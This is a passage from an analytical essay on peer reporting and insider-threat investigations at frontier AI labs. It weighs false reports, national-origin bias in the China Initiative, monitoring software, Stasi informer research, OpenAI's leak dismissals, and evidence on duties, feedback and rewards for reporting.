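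Next, an investigator should secure the relevant logs and compare them with the report before questioning the teammate. The logs may also show what else changed while logging was off. The investigator should look as hard for an innocent explanation as for evidence of wrongdoing. In Chen's case, an early conversation with the coworker who supplied the password would have explained a good deal.

A small group from security, personnel and the legal team can then decide what to do. A security specialist may recognize a method of theft, while someone from personnel may know that the reporter and the accused have been feuding for months. The lawyer can stop the others from promising or threatening something the lab can't lawfully do. The group needs to see all the evidence. The officials who proposed and approved Chen's firing never saw some of the evidence in her favor, because the agents had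 chosen what went into the file.

The response should match the evidence and the possible harm. If the teammate changed the wrong setting and lied out of embarrassment, a warning and a fix to the permissions may be enough. Companies seem to be moving in this direction. According to NAVEX, training and discipline became more common outcomes in 2025, while dismissals fell in several major categories of misconduct.

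Before any lasting penalty, the accused should get a hearing. They need to know the specific allegation, see the evidence (including anything that helps them), and have time to answer. They should be able to bring an adviser and appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. The lab can usually do all this without naming the person who reported them, although on a small team the facts may reveal who it was.

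Questioning people too early can warn them, as it did the spy Glenn Souther, but once the lab has copied the logs and limited access, it has much less reason to delay. Investigators should also avoid turning an interview into a memory test. Yang (2026), in *Testimony of John C. Yang*, a statement to Congress by the head of an Asian American civil rights group, says that Chen told agents she had last seen her classmate in 2011, but qualified her answer with "I think". The correct year was 2012, and prosecutors treated her answer as a false statement.

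Records of reports should expire. If the lab disproves a report, it should promptly remove the accused person's name, subject to any legal duty to keep records. It is harder to decide how long to keep unresolved reports. The 1996 hunch about Ana Montes became useful four years later, and a two-year limit would have deleted the record of it by then. A lab might keep unresolved reports for five years, open only to the small group and never to managers deciding on promotions. Some innocent people would then have a suspicion on file for years, which would be a harm even if they never found out.

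### Grudges, odd behavior and national origin

Some false reports are malicious. A jealous colleague who knows what worries the security team can describe a rival in those terms. The lab shouldn't dismiss a report because the reporter dislikes the accused, since enemies sometimes notice real misconduct, but it should give that reporter's opinion little weight and check the facts. It should punish reporters only if they knew their report was false. Nearly all honest reports in the invented lab are mistaken, so punishing mistakes would soon end reporting.

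People also report behavior they find strange, such as avoiding team lunches and answering questions bluntly. Lists of warning signs can make this worse by letting people describe a colleague they dislike in official terms.

National origin is the most serious case, because some people consider it evidence. Suppose a quarter of the invented lab's staff were born in China, along with half of its saboteurs, a deliberately unfavorable assumption. A given Chinese-born employee would have a 0.2% chance of being guilty, compared with 0.1% for the staff as a whole. A lab that acted on this difference would put about 750 people under suspicion, and at least 748 of them would be innocent.

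Prejudice also makes reports less informative. If colleagues wrongly reported 3% of innocent Chinese-born staff instead of 1%, and nothing else in the original example changed, only about 1% of reports about Chinese-born staff would be correct. Investigators should therefore require more corroboration when a report concerns someone whom colleagues are quick to suspect, though they may be tempted to require less.

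A security office can have the same prejudice. Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says* describes a Commerce Department unit that investigated employees without authority and habitually targeted people of Chinese and Middle Eastern descent. Grassley (2021), a Republican senator, wrote in a letter that the Senate report came from the committee's minority staff and drew on more than two dozen whistleblowers. APA Justice's *End the 10 Years of Injustice for Sherry Chen*, an advocacy page, links the unit to Chen's case. A lab should have someone outside the security team review which employees it investigates and why.

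### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, accused China of building its economy on "fraud, theft and strong-arm tactics" (The Daily Northwestern, 2025).

The government could cite real cases. In a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022), the official in charge of the department's national security work, mentioned four recent espionage prosecutions involving China. He also said that Chinese agents had stolen advanced semiconductor technology and seeds that took years of research to develop.

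Over time, prosecutors brought many cases without charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The Daily Northwestern cites an MIT Technology Review analysis that found at least 150 defendants in 77 cases. According to Yang, only 19 of those cases included charges under the Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from US grant agencies. The department argued that this was fraud, because an agency might have refused the money if it had known. Thomas reports that prosecutors said Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, might have been ineligible for NASA funding because of his undisclosed work with a Beijing university.

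The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) counted seven of these prosecutions that failed. Prosecutors dropped five cases over two days in July 2021 and another earlier that month, and a judge acquitted Hu in September. The National Academies' *Case against U.S. Engineering Professor Gang Chen Is Dismissed* (2022) records that in January 2022 prosecutors also dropped the case against Chen, an MIT engineer accused of leaving Chinese affiliations out of a grant application.

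MIT supported Gang Chen and paid his legal costs, while the University of Tennessee fired Hu after his arrest and took him back only once the case had failed, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). An employer that treats an arrest as proof of guilt does further harm to someone the government has wrongly accused.

A few failed cases don't prove bias, since prosecutors lose cases of every kind. MIT Technology Review describes broader evidence from a study by the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. The study covered economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2020 and found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted. We would expect this pattern if prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence, though differences between the cases could also explain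 some of it.

Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022. He maintained that the department had acted on genuine security concerns, but said that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" that it held cases against people with ties to China to a lower standard. In research cases, his division would now consider whether the person meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and whether it affected national or economic security. It would also consider civil or administrative remedies, and voluntarily correcting an old disclosure would count against prosecution. A lab could similarly respond to an undeclared outside job by first asking the employee to declare it.

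The China Initiative still has supporters. In September 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with language to revive it, and Representative Tom Cole defended the provision as a response to Chinese technology theft, according to Advancing Justice | AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. AASF's *Community Victory* (2026) reports that the final bill left the provision out.

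The initiative frightened many people who had not been accused. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers, and 31% feared that others might report what they said or did to the US or Chinese government.

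Xie and colleagues surveyed volunteers for AASF, a group that campaigned against the initiative, and warn that their results may exaggerate the harm. Two similar surveys gave broadly consistent results. The initiative and anti-Asian violence during the pandemic both contributed to the fear.

The fear of colleagues had some basis. Yang describes faculty at the University of Cincinnati who said that FBI agents had come to their homes and workplaces, asked them to inform on Chinese colleagues, and implied that they would face more scrutiny if they refused. A lab that asked its staff to watch colleagues from particular countries would probably create the same fear and might lose researchers it badly needs.

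### Automated analysis of staff behavior

Software can examine far more activity than colleagues or investigators can. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), a paper from a US intelligence and security industry association, describes systems that learn each employee's usual pattern of logins and file access and flag departures from it. Some also analyze messages for signs of anger or disengagement. These tools can find a slow series of small downloads that no teammate would notice and gather scattered records for an investigator.

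INSA acknowledges that the software can misread behavior, reproduce bias and miss insiders who disguise what they do. It recommends that people review the results, but gives no error rates. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each day, a lab of 3,000 would get three false alarms a day, or about 750 in a working year. If the lab had three saboteurs and the software caught them all, more than 99% of that year's alarms would still be false.

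Monitoring software may raise more false alarms at frontier labs than at most employers because staff habits there change so quickly. A researcher who starts running 50 AI agents overnight may open thousands of files at 3 a.m. for good reasons. A skilled insider could also increase their downloads gradually until the software treated the higher volume as normal.

A system can learn bias from the examples used to train it. If past investigations were mostly of Chinese-born staff, the case records will make those employees look riskier. Removing nationality from the data may not help, because languages, travel and contacts abroad can reveal it.

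Analyzing the tone of messages seems a particularly bad idea for a lab. INSA wants employers to notice every pattern of disengagement but not to treat every disengaged employee as a threat. If a researcher writes angrily that a launch is unsafe, tone analysis could flag them as a disgruntled employee, even though the lab needs to hear that kind of disagreement.

Software is more useful for narrow factual questions, such as who switched off the logging and whether the same account copied anything while it was off. The investigator and the teammate can both check the answers. A risk score of 87 out of 100 is much harder for an accused person to challenge, so labs should not present one at a hearing without the records it is based on.

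## What reporting on colleagues does to trust and open disagreement

Labs learn much of what they know about their own mistakes from staff who volunteer it. For example, a researcher might admit to testing the wrong version of a model, or an engineer might say in a meeting that a result looks too good. Peer reporting could discourage this if staff believe that colleagues may report what they say and can't tell which remarks would count against them. They may then admit fewer mistakes and keep their doubts to themselves, and the lab could end up knowing less than it did before it introduced reporting.

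Fear of being reported can also make innocent people look guilty. Suppose the teammate in the missing-logs case only changed the wrong setting. In a lab where people freely admit such mistakes, the teammate says so and the two of them fix it. But if any slip may reach the security team, the teammate has a reason to blame a full disk, the same false excuse that made the engineer suspicious.

Even a mild drop in people's willingness to admit mistakes could outweigh the benefit of a reporting rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff admit 400 mistakes a year, and that one in a hundred would have caused serious harm if hidden. A rule that made people a quarter less willing to admit mistakes would hide 100 of them, including one serious one. To do more good than harm, the rule would have to expose more than one equally harmful act of theft or sabotage a year, and such acts are presumably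 rare. Nobody has published the real numbers for a lab, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### Informers in East Germany

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the Stasi, the East German secret police. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. Historians have long said that the informing ruined trust. That claim is hard to prove by comparing heavily and lightly watched areas, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the state and each other.

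Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, avoided this problem by using differences in Stasi surveillance between East German districts. The central government made nearly all policy, and the districts could not pass laws. But each Stasi district office decided how to watch its territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. Neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border therefore lived under the same laws but with different numbers of informers.

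The researchers compared such pairs of counties. A county might still have had extra informers for some local reason, so they predicted each county's number from the average for the other counties in its district and used that prediction instead of the actual number. They also found that voter turnout, unemployment and religion in the 1920s and 1930s were unrelated to how many informers a county had fifty years later, which suggests that the paired counties had started out alike.

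The study measured outcomes with a household survey that expanded to East Germany in June 1990. It assigned people to the county where they lived in 1989, even if they later moved. In 2003 and 2008, well over a decade after the Stasi was dissolved, the survey included questions about trust in strangers.

The average county had about 38 active informers per 10,000 residents. An increase of about 14 per 10,000 (one standard deviation) lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, a small change but a long-lasting one. The effect on interest in politics was more than twice as large. The share of people who intended to vote fell by 4.5 percentage points, and monthly income fell by 84 euros. Political interest is probably the closest thing in the study to speaking up at work, so it is worrying that the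 effect on it was among the largest.

Informer density differed by 0.15 percentage points between neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border, only slightly more than the 0.12 between neighbors in the same district, so the estimates rest on modest differences. They also capture the effects of everything a zealous Stasi office did, including arrests, and can't isolate the effect of informing. Still, the design is much better than a simple comparison of regions, and Lichter and colleagues reached the same conclusion about trust in the version published in an economics journal in 2021.

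### Software that watches employees

Research on workplace monitoring covers ordinary companies, where the watcher is usually a program rather than a colleague. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, by Downes, summarizes two studies by Chase Thiel, a business professor at the University of Wyoming, and colleagues. The first surveyed more than a hundred employees and found that monitored ones were more likely to steal equipment or work slowly on purpose. The survey can't show that monitoring caused this, because employers may monitor staff who already misbehave. In the second study, the researchers told half of about 200 people that they would be under surveillance during a series of tasks, and that half cheated more.

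Thiel's team concluded that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct because catching bad behavior seems to be someone else's job. In Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022), Thiel described monitored workers' attitude as "They don't trust me, they don't value me", and said the reaction was worst when employers used monitoring to punish. The harm was smaller when people felt their employer treated them fairly, according to *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, the team's article as reposted by EQ Consultants.

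Pooled research gives a milder picture. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that employees had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive, and that monitoring without a stated purpose was not linked to better performance. A later journal version combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, so it accounted for about 1% of the differences in stress between people.

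So the average harm looks real but small. None of these studies measured whether people raised doubts in meetings or admitted to failed experiments, the behaviors a lab would least want to lose.

### How closely a lab's reporting line resembles either

| | Stasi informers | Monitoring software | A well-run reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the information | Friends and colleagues whom an officer recruited | A program | Anyone who happens to see something |
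| What they gather | Whatever the officer wanted to know | Everything the program can record | A particular act |
| Whether people know what counts | No | Sometimes | Yes, if the lab publishes a short list |
| Worst outcome for the person | Prison, and trouble for relatives too | Dismissal | Dismissal, and prosecution for a crime |

At East Germany's average density, a lab of 3,000 people would have about 11 active informers. A lab that asks all its staff to report has 3,000 potential informers, but that doesn't mean it must be far worse, because secrecy and vagueness caused much of the harm in East Germany. People didn't know who was informing or what might be held against them, and the Stasi spread distorted stories to discredit its targets. An employee who dislikes a lab's rules can also leave, although a visa or unvested shares may make that difficult.

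We can therefore infer almost nothing about a lab from the size of the Stasi effect. The conditions that produced it are more useful, because a lab could recreate some of them without meaning to. If a lab asks staff to report anything odd, keeps secret files on who seems unhappy and never explains what happens to a report, it moves closer to the conditions in the left-hand column. The closest evidence from a modern research workplace comes from the United States, where the China Initiative helped spread a fear of being reported among Chinese-origin scientists.

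If Thiel's explanation is right, monitoring software takes responsibility away from employees, while a duty to report gives them some, which may help the lab. But a reporting duty could have the same bad effect as software if it makes people feel distrusted.

### Hospital teams that admitted more errors

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson expected hospital teams that worked well together to make fewer drug errors. She surveyed staff in eight hospital units about their teams and managers, while trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in the same units.

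The results, published in 1996, were the reverse of what Edmondson had expected. Units with better relationships and more supportive nurse managers had higher recorded error rates, and the highest rate was about ten times the lowest. She suspected that staff in the better units were simply more willing to talk about errors. An assistant who knew neither the survey results nor the error counts then observed the units and judged how openly people spoke. The more open units tended to have more recorded errors.

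Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each had made. Some of the open units may have had sicker patients and more drugs to give, and so more chances to make errors. But the idea has held up well in later research on what Edmondson called psychological safety, the shared belief that people can take risks such as admitting a mistake without suffering for it.

For a lab, this means that more reports may be a better sign than fewer. It also weakens the assumption that a lab must choose between trust and reporting, because Edmondson's units with more trust also reported more errors. But the nurses were mostly talking about errors within their own team and expected help in fixing them. The study can't show that trust survives reporting a colleague to a security investigator.

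A lab can keep honest mistakes separate from deliberate wrongdoing by giving mistakes their own reporting route. If employees can write "I turned off logging by accident" in a team record that nobody uses for discipline, they have less reason to invent an excuse. A spy could use the same route as cover, but an early written admission would give investigators something to check.

### Misconduct that everyone knows about

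Doing nothing about bad behavior can damage trust too. In experiments published in 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put students in groups of four and gave them money that they could keep or put into a shared fund. Everyone gained if all four contributed, but each student gained more by keeping the money while the others contributed. Contributions fell round after round when students couldn't punish one another, and rose when they could pay a little to fine one another.

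Similarly, if a research team knows that a colleague altered a test result and kept the job, other people may stop relying on the team's numbers or decide that honest reporting is foolish. There is less evidence for this from real workplaces than from laboratory experiments, though it fits the survey of restaurant staff, who were more inclined to report theft when it hurt their group.

Two later experiments complicate the case for punishment. In 2006, Laetitia Mulder and colleagues found that people who had played under a system of penalties that was then removed trusted each other less than people who had never had one. The first group had apparently concluded that others cooperated only out of fear. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a version of the shared-fund game in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, players often fined people who had contributed *more*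 than they themselves had, and cooperation improved little or not at all.

That last result illustrates what can go wrong in an AI lab. People may use a penalty against anyone who makes them look bad, including a colleague who keeps asking why the team skipped a safety test.

### The 2011 order on insider threats

In October 2011, after Chelsea Manning had passed a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered agencies that use classified computer networks to set up insider threat programs. In 2013 FedSmith, a news site for US federal employees, repeated the accusation that the order in effect required all government staff, even those without clearances, "to police fellow workers as potential security threats".

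That overstates the order. It did not mention a duty for everyone to watch everyone else, and it barred the programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The critics had a stronger case about how agencies might apply it. Some agencies extended their programs well beyond staff who handled secrets, and an official who wants to find leakers may not check whether a disclosure was lawful.

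In 2014, Senator Grassley told the Senate that his staff had asked the FBI how its insider threat program would distinguish a whistleblower from a threat. According to Grassley, the officials replied that whistleblowers could register as such, then left about ten minutes into the meeting. A clause protecting whistleblowers is of little use if the people running the program can't explain how they follow it. The debate shows that such a program could plausibly make federal employees speak less freely, but nobody seems to have measured whether or how often this happened.

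### OpenAI's dismissals in 2024

OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The Information named them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, and said it was unclear what either had leaked. Much more is publicly known about Aschenbrenner's case, mostly because he has talked about it.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights. He shared it with a few colleagues and leaders, and after a security incident some weeks later, he sent it to members of the board. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that in that incident a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology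 from staff discussions, and that the company told its employees but not the FBI. Aschenbrenner said HR gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

The alleged leak was a different document. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers some ideas about future safety and security measures, after removing a reference to a planned computing cluster, and that colleagues routinely did the same sort of thing. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him because he had already been warned over the memo.

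According to NDTV, OpenAI denies that it dismissed him over the issues he took to colleagues and the board. A spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation".

These accounts conflict on a point of fact that outsiders can't resolve. Aschenbrenner's is much more detailed, but he had lost his job and had an obvious interest in how people saw that. He admits that he "ruffled some feathers" and was not always diplomatic. OpenAI gave only a short denial, as employers often do about personnel matters. Both sides may be sincere if managers thought they were punishing the way he raised the concern rather than the concern itself, though his colleagues would hardly notice the difference.

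The order of events he describes is more troubling than the document. He says that a lawyer first asked about his views on AI progress and government involvement, and about his team's loyalty to the company, and that investigators then searched his digital records and found the document, which was over six months old. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* suggests that, in his telling, OpenAI was looking for a reason to fire him. If a lab searches everything a researcher has written in a year, it will probably find some breach of a confidentiality rule, so an investigation that starts with questions about someone's opinions can end in a formally justified dismissal.

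OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 raised the same problem. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the three had helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their role in the investigation doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed them. But safety researchers consult outsiders as part of their work, so a strict leak policy will catch them more often than most engineers, even if nobody at the company wants to silence them.

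Some lab staff already expect that using official channels will hurt them. AIWI, a whistleblower support group, quotes an insider who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". People who talk to such a group are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the quote doesn't show how common this view is.

### Software that looks for leakers

OpenAI's security team has reportedly used a custom version of ChatGPT to find the source of leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays The Information's reporting, the tool can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. When the team gives it a news article, it finds the files or channels that contained the published information and lists who had access to them. The report rests on one anonymous source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has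 caught anyone this way.

There is a reasonable case for such a tool, since labs do lose valuable secrets and a list drawn from access records is fairer than asking managers who seems disgruntled. But being on the list is weak evidence that someone leaked. If 60 people could open a document and one leaked it, the other 59 are innocent, and investigators may be tempted to start with the known critics on the list.

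The same search could reveal who made an anonymous safety report. Staff who know the tool exists may assume that somebody at the lab might use it this way, whether or not anyone would.

They may go outside the lab instead. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI companies, or people close to them, disclosed something anonymously. Sixteen concerned AI safety, and most of the disclosures went to the press. Because AIWI chose the cases, they can't show a trend, but they do show that hunting for leakers has not stopped people from talking. A lab that frightens staff away from its own channels may learn about its problems from the press.

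### Why dissent is useless as a sign of disloyalty

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The number had passed 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026), and Willison later counted 1,324. OpenAI's chief scientist also signed.

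The letter was dissent only in a limited sense, since the boss, Amodei, signed it and it made a request to the government without accusing any company. But the signatories were publicly worried about the speed of work that their own employers do, so a security team that treated such worry as a warning sign would have to treat Amodei as a possible risk too.

Another letter from 2026 was closer to defiance. In it, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time.

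Suppose that 300 people sign a letter at the invented lab, which has 3,000 staff and three saboteurs. There is no evidence that saboteurs are more likely to sign, but even if they were twice as likely as anyone else, each signatory would have about a 0.2% chance of being one. An investigator who looked into all 300 would most likely find nobody and would frighten staff. A careful saboteur also has good reason not to sign, because signing draws attention.

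### Safeguards for people who disagree

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' concern that broad protection would make companies unmanageable or let staff release trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing. These fears are reasonable, and any safeguard has to leave the lab able to investigate a real theft.

The most useful safeguard is probably to separate leak inquiries from safety reports. Different people should handle them, and leak investigators should not be able to read the safety channel or search for who used it. Before going through the messages of someone who recently raised a safety concern, they should need approval from a person outside the security team and the suspect's management. They should ask only about the alleged act, such as whether the suspect sent a particular file, and not whether the suspect's team is loyal.

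Filing a safety complaint would give a thief little protection, because the complaint would change who approves the search but would not prevent it. In an emergency, the lab could still suspend access first and get approval the same day.

A company can easily give the people who handle reports a conflict of interest by accident. Transformer pointed out in late 2025 that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaints. The compliance team has since taken over the central role, but it also answers to the company's leaders.

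Labs should protect dissent in writing and name the specific acts they protect. A lab could promise never to treat criticizing its safety policy, signing an open letter or taking a concern to the board as evidence of disloyalty. It should also protect people who refuse to sign things. Aschenbrenner says he was pressured to sign the staff letter during OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023, and that investigators later asked what he had been doing at the time.

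The same document should say what staff may share with outside researchers, since both OpenAI disputes were about that. A lab could name a few people who must approve or refuse a request within two working days. Researchers would then be safe if they followed the process, and skipping it would break a clear rule. If approval usually took a month, people would bypass the process and the confusion would return.

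Outside oversight would let staff check whether the lab keeps these promises. In June 2024, current and former lab employees asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. AIWI also wants companies to publish figures on reports and retaliation complaints, measure how much staff trust the system, and commission independent audits.

To check whether a lab is using investigations against its critics, an auditor could compare how common raising safety concerns is among investigated staff and among all staff. If 5% of all staff raised a safety concern last year but 30% of those investigated for leaks had done so, something may be wrong. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, because safety staff handle sensitive results and talk to outsiders more than most, or it could be chance if there are only a handful of inquiries a year.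 The auditor would therefore have to read the files, and a lab that refuses to allow this gives its staff little reason to believe the policy.

Rules against leaking have to apply to executives too. Senior people also talk to journalists and investors, and they can often authorize their own disclosures. If a leak-detection tool searches only researchers' messages, or a vice president gets a private warning for something that gets an engineer fired, staff will conclude that the company is punishing criticism rather than leaking. An executive criticized in a safety report should have no part in any leak inquiry into the person who made the report.

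## Measures that raise reporting and the evidence for each

Nobody has published a test of how to raise reporting in a frontier lab. The evidence comes from colleges, hospitals, airlines, police departments and Afghan schools, and much of it concerns what people say they would do. Some measures are cheap and harmless enough to adopt despite the limited evidence. Others, such as cash rewards, could reduce reporting.

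### A duty to report

A lab can require staff to report certain acts. Colleges offer a useful comparison because only some have an honor code, in which students promise not to cheat. Some of these codes also require students who see cheating to confront the cheater or make a formal report.

Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report* gives results from a 1999 survey by Donald McCabe, a leading researcher on student cheating. At colleges with an honor code, 30% of students said they would report someone they saw cheating on a major test, compared with 13% at colleges without one. For reporting a friend, the figures were 6% and 2%.

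In the same survey, 36% of students at code colleges said they had seen cheating on a test, and 6% said they had reported someone. At other colleges, 56% had seen it and 5% had reported someone. So roughly one witness in six made a report at code colleges, compared with one in eleven elsewhere.

Honest students may prefer colleges with honor codes, which would explain some of the gap. In *Dishonesty in academic environments* (2001), McCabe, Linda Treviño and Kenneth Butterfield examined the reporting requirement itself. Stronger requirements were generally associated with more reporting and less cheating, but a campus's culture of integrity seemed to matter more. A lab that copies only the rule should therefore expect a smaller effect.

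In the Kansas State figures, 28% of students at colleges with a code admitted to falsifying lab or research data, compared with 22% at those without one. About half the students in each group didn't think this was serious cheating. A general promise to be honest may do little to prevent an act that people don't regard as dishonest, so a lab's rule should mention altered test results by name.

There is some experimental evidence that ordering people to report misconduct works. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, gave people in a laboratory the chance to report misconduct to an authority that could punish it. People were more likely to report when they were simply commanded to, and also when they faced a fine for staying silent. But reporting a friend at work is much harder than obeying such a command in a laboratory.

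In medicine, many cases go unreported despite a duty to report them. The American Medical Association's ethics code tells doctors to report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but in the 2010 survey, a third of the doctors who knew of such a colleague had not reported the latest case. Since 2010, Australian law has required doctors to report colleagues for conduct such as practicing while drunk. Doctors' groups complained that the law discouraged sick doctors from seeking treatment, because the doctor treating them might have to report them. In 2020, most of the country raised the threshold for reports by treating practitioners.

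A duty to report can also make investigations harder. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Why Mandatory Corruption Reporting Requirements May Prove Counterproductive* (2021) points out that employees who failed to report corruption have a reason to tell investigators they knew nothing, since admitting they knew would expose them to discipline. In a lab, the only employee who heard a teammate's excuse for missing logs might deny hearing it.

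A lab could give late reporters less reason to lie by promising not to punish them for the delay if they answer investigators honestly. This weakens the duty to report, but a plain instruction to report may achieve much of what a threat of punishment would. The lab can still punish managers who fail to pass on written reports. Doing so gives witnesses no reason to lie, and a manager who received a concern in writing can't plausibly claim ignorance of it.

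### Clear examples and practice

A duty to report helps little if people can't tell when it applies. PERSEREC (2019) reviewed earlier research and interviewed experts to find ways to get more supervisors to report. The experts recommended more training with realistic scenarios and better relationships between supervisors and security managers. Some also wanted the Defense Department to hold people accountable for failing to report. This is informed advice, but PERSEREC did not test whether any of it raised reporting.

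The researchers also considered a set of British tools for assessing employees. They judged the tools unsuitable for assessing all employees with a clearance, but an excellent example of how to assess people in high-risk jobs. PERSEREC later built a prototype online guide for supervisors that covers 18 kinds of concerning behavior, such as threats and conflicts with coworkers, and lists places to get help. Davison (2024) notes in *In-Depth Research Report Examines the Barriers for Insider Threat Reporting* that CISA has published two templates for insider threat reports.

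Good training in how to report is wasted if the person who receives the report doesn't know what to do with it. Dickerhoof and colleagues suggested giving the Defense Department's security managers a desk reference, and asked whether security manager should always be a person's main job rather than an extra duty.

A practice session in a lab could take half an hour. A team would read three versions of the missing-logs case. In the first, a ticket shows that a senior engineer approved the change. In the second, the teammate admits to a mistake as soon as someone asks. In the third, the teammate gives a plainly false excuse. Team members would say what they would do in each case, and someone from the security team would explain what happens after a report.

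Most of the practice cases should have innocent explanations, as most real ones presumably do. If every case in the training ends with a spy, staff will learn to suspect each other and will send the security team many mistaken reports. The sessions also let staff meet the people they would report to, which may be worth as much as the content.

### Telling people what came of a report

People have little reason to report if they expect nothing to happen afterward. Fiorin (2022), in *Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing*, tested a similar idea with 2,040 employees of 151 schools in Afghanistan. Unannounced visits to schools in the region had found about 18% of staff absent. Some had good reasons, such as illness or danger, but others were working a second job.

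Fiorin's team phoned the employees and asked in confidence which colleagues had been absent. They told a randomly chosen group that the education ministry might receive their answers, and gave examples of the penalties an absent colleague could face. They promised the others that the answers would be used only for research. When no reward was offered, 15.2% of those told about the ministry reported a colleague's recent absence, compared with 6.4% of those promised research use only.

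This is striking because the first group knew they might get a colleague into trouble. In later interviews, many of those who approved of reporting said they felt a personal responsibility to fight absence and corruption, which may explain the first group's behavior.

Fiorin varied whether a report could have consequences, but not whether the reporter later heard about them. No comparable experiment seems to have tested such feedback alone. Feedback is probably still worthwhile, because staff have little reason to believe that a lab acts on reports if they never hear of it doing so.

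The accused person's privacy limits what the lab can tell an engineer who reported a teammate. It could say, "We checked the records, found an innocent explanation and closed the case," which gives the engineer a reason to stop suspecting the teammate. If the lab disciplined the teammate, it might say only that it had acted on the report. The lab could also give all staff a yearly summary of the kinds of reports it received and their outcomes. A lab with only a few cases a year would have to combine several years or leave out details to keep colleagues from guessing who was involved.

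### Paying for reports

Fiorin also offered some employees money for each colleague they reported absent. The table shows the share of employees who reported a recent absence.

| | Ministry might act on the report | Report used only for research |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 15% | 6% |
| Reward | 10% | 12% |

The reward nearly doubled reporting when a report could not hurt anyone, but cut reporting by about a third when it could. The sum was the same in both cases, so it can't simply have been too small to interest people. In interviews a few months later, 42% of school staff said unpaid reporting was wrong, and 69% had reservations about paid reporting. Fiorin concluded that many people refuse to take money for harming a colleague, even when they would report the same colleague without pay.

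Paying for reports did not make them less accurate, contrary to a common fear. Employees who were absent during surprise visits were about three times as likely to be reported as those who were present. A much larger reward might still tempt people to lie.

Two other studies support the idea that payment can crowd out a sense of duty. *The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) used experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees to compare rewards, legal protections, duties and penalties. In some cases, offering money led to less reporting. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which reward programs could also lead to less reporting than offering no reward. Both studies asked about hypothetical cases, so the Afghan experiment deserves more weight.

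There is also good evidence that financial rewards increase reporting. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment about law-breaking that benefits a company at the public's expense. Financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report it and did not substantially weaken their other motives. Under the False Claims Act, which pays people who expose fraud against the US government, stronger incentives have led to more lawsuits and a higher share of settlements.

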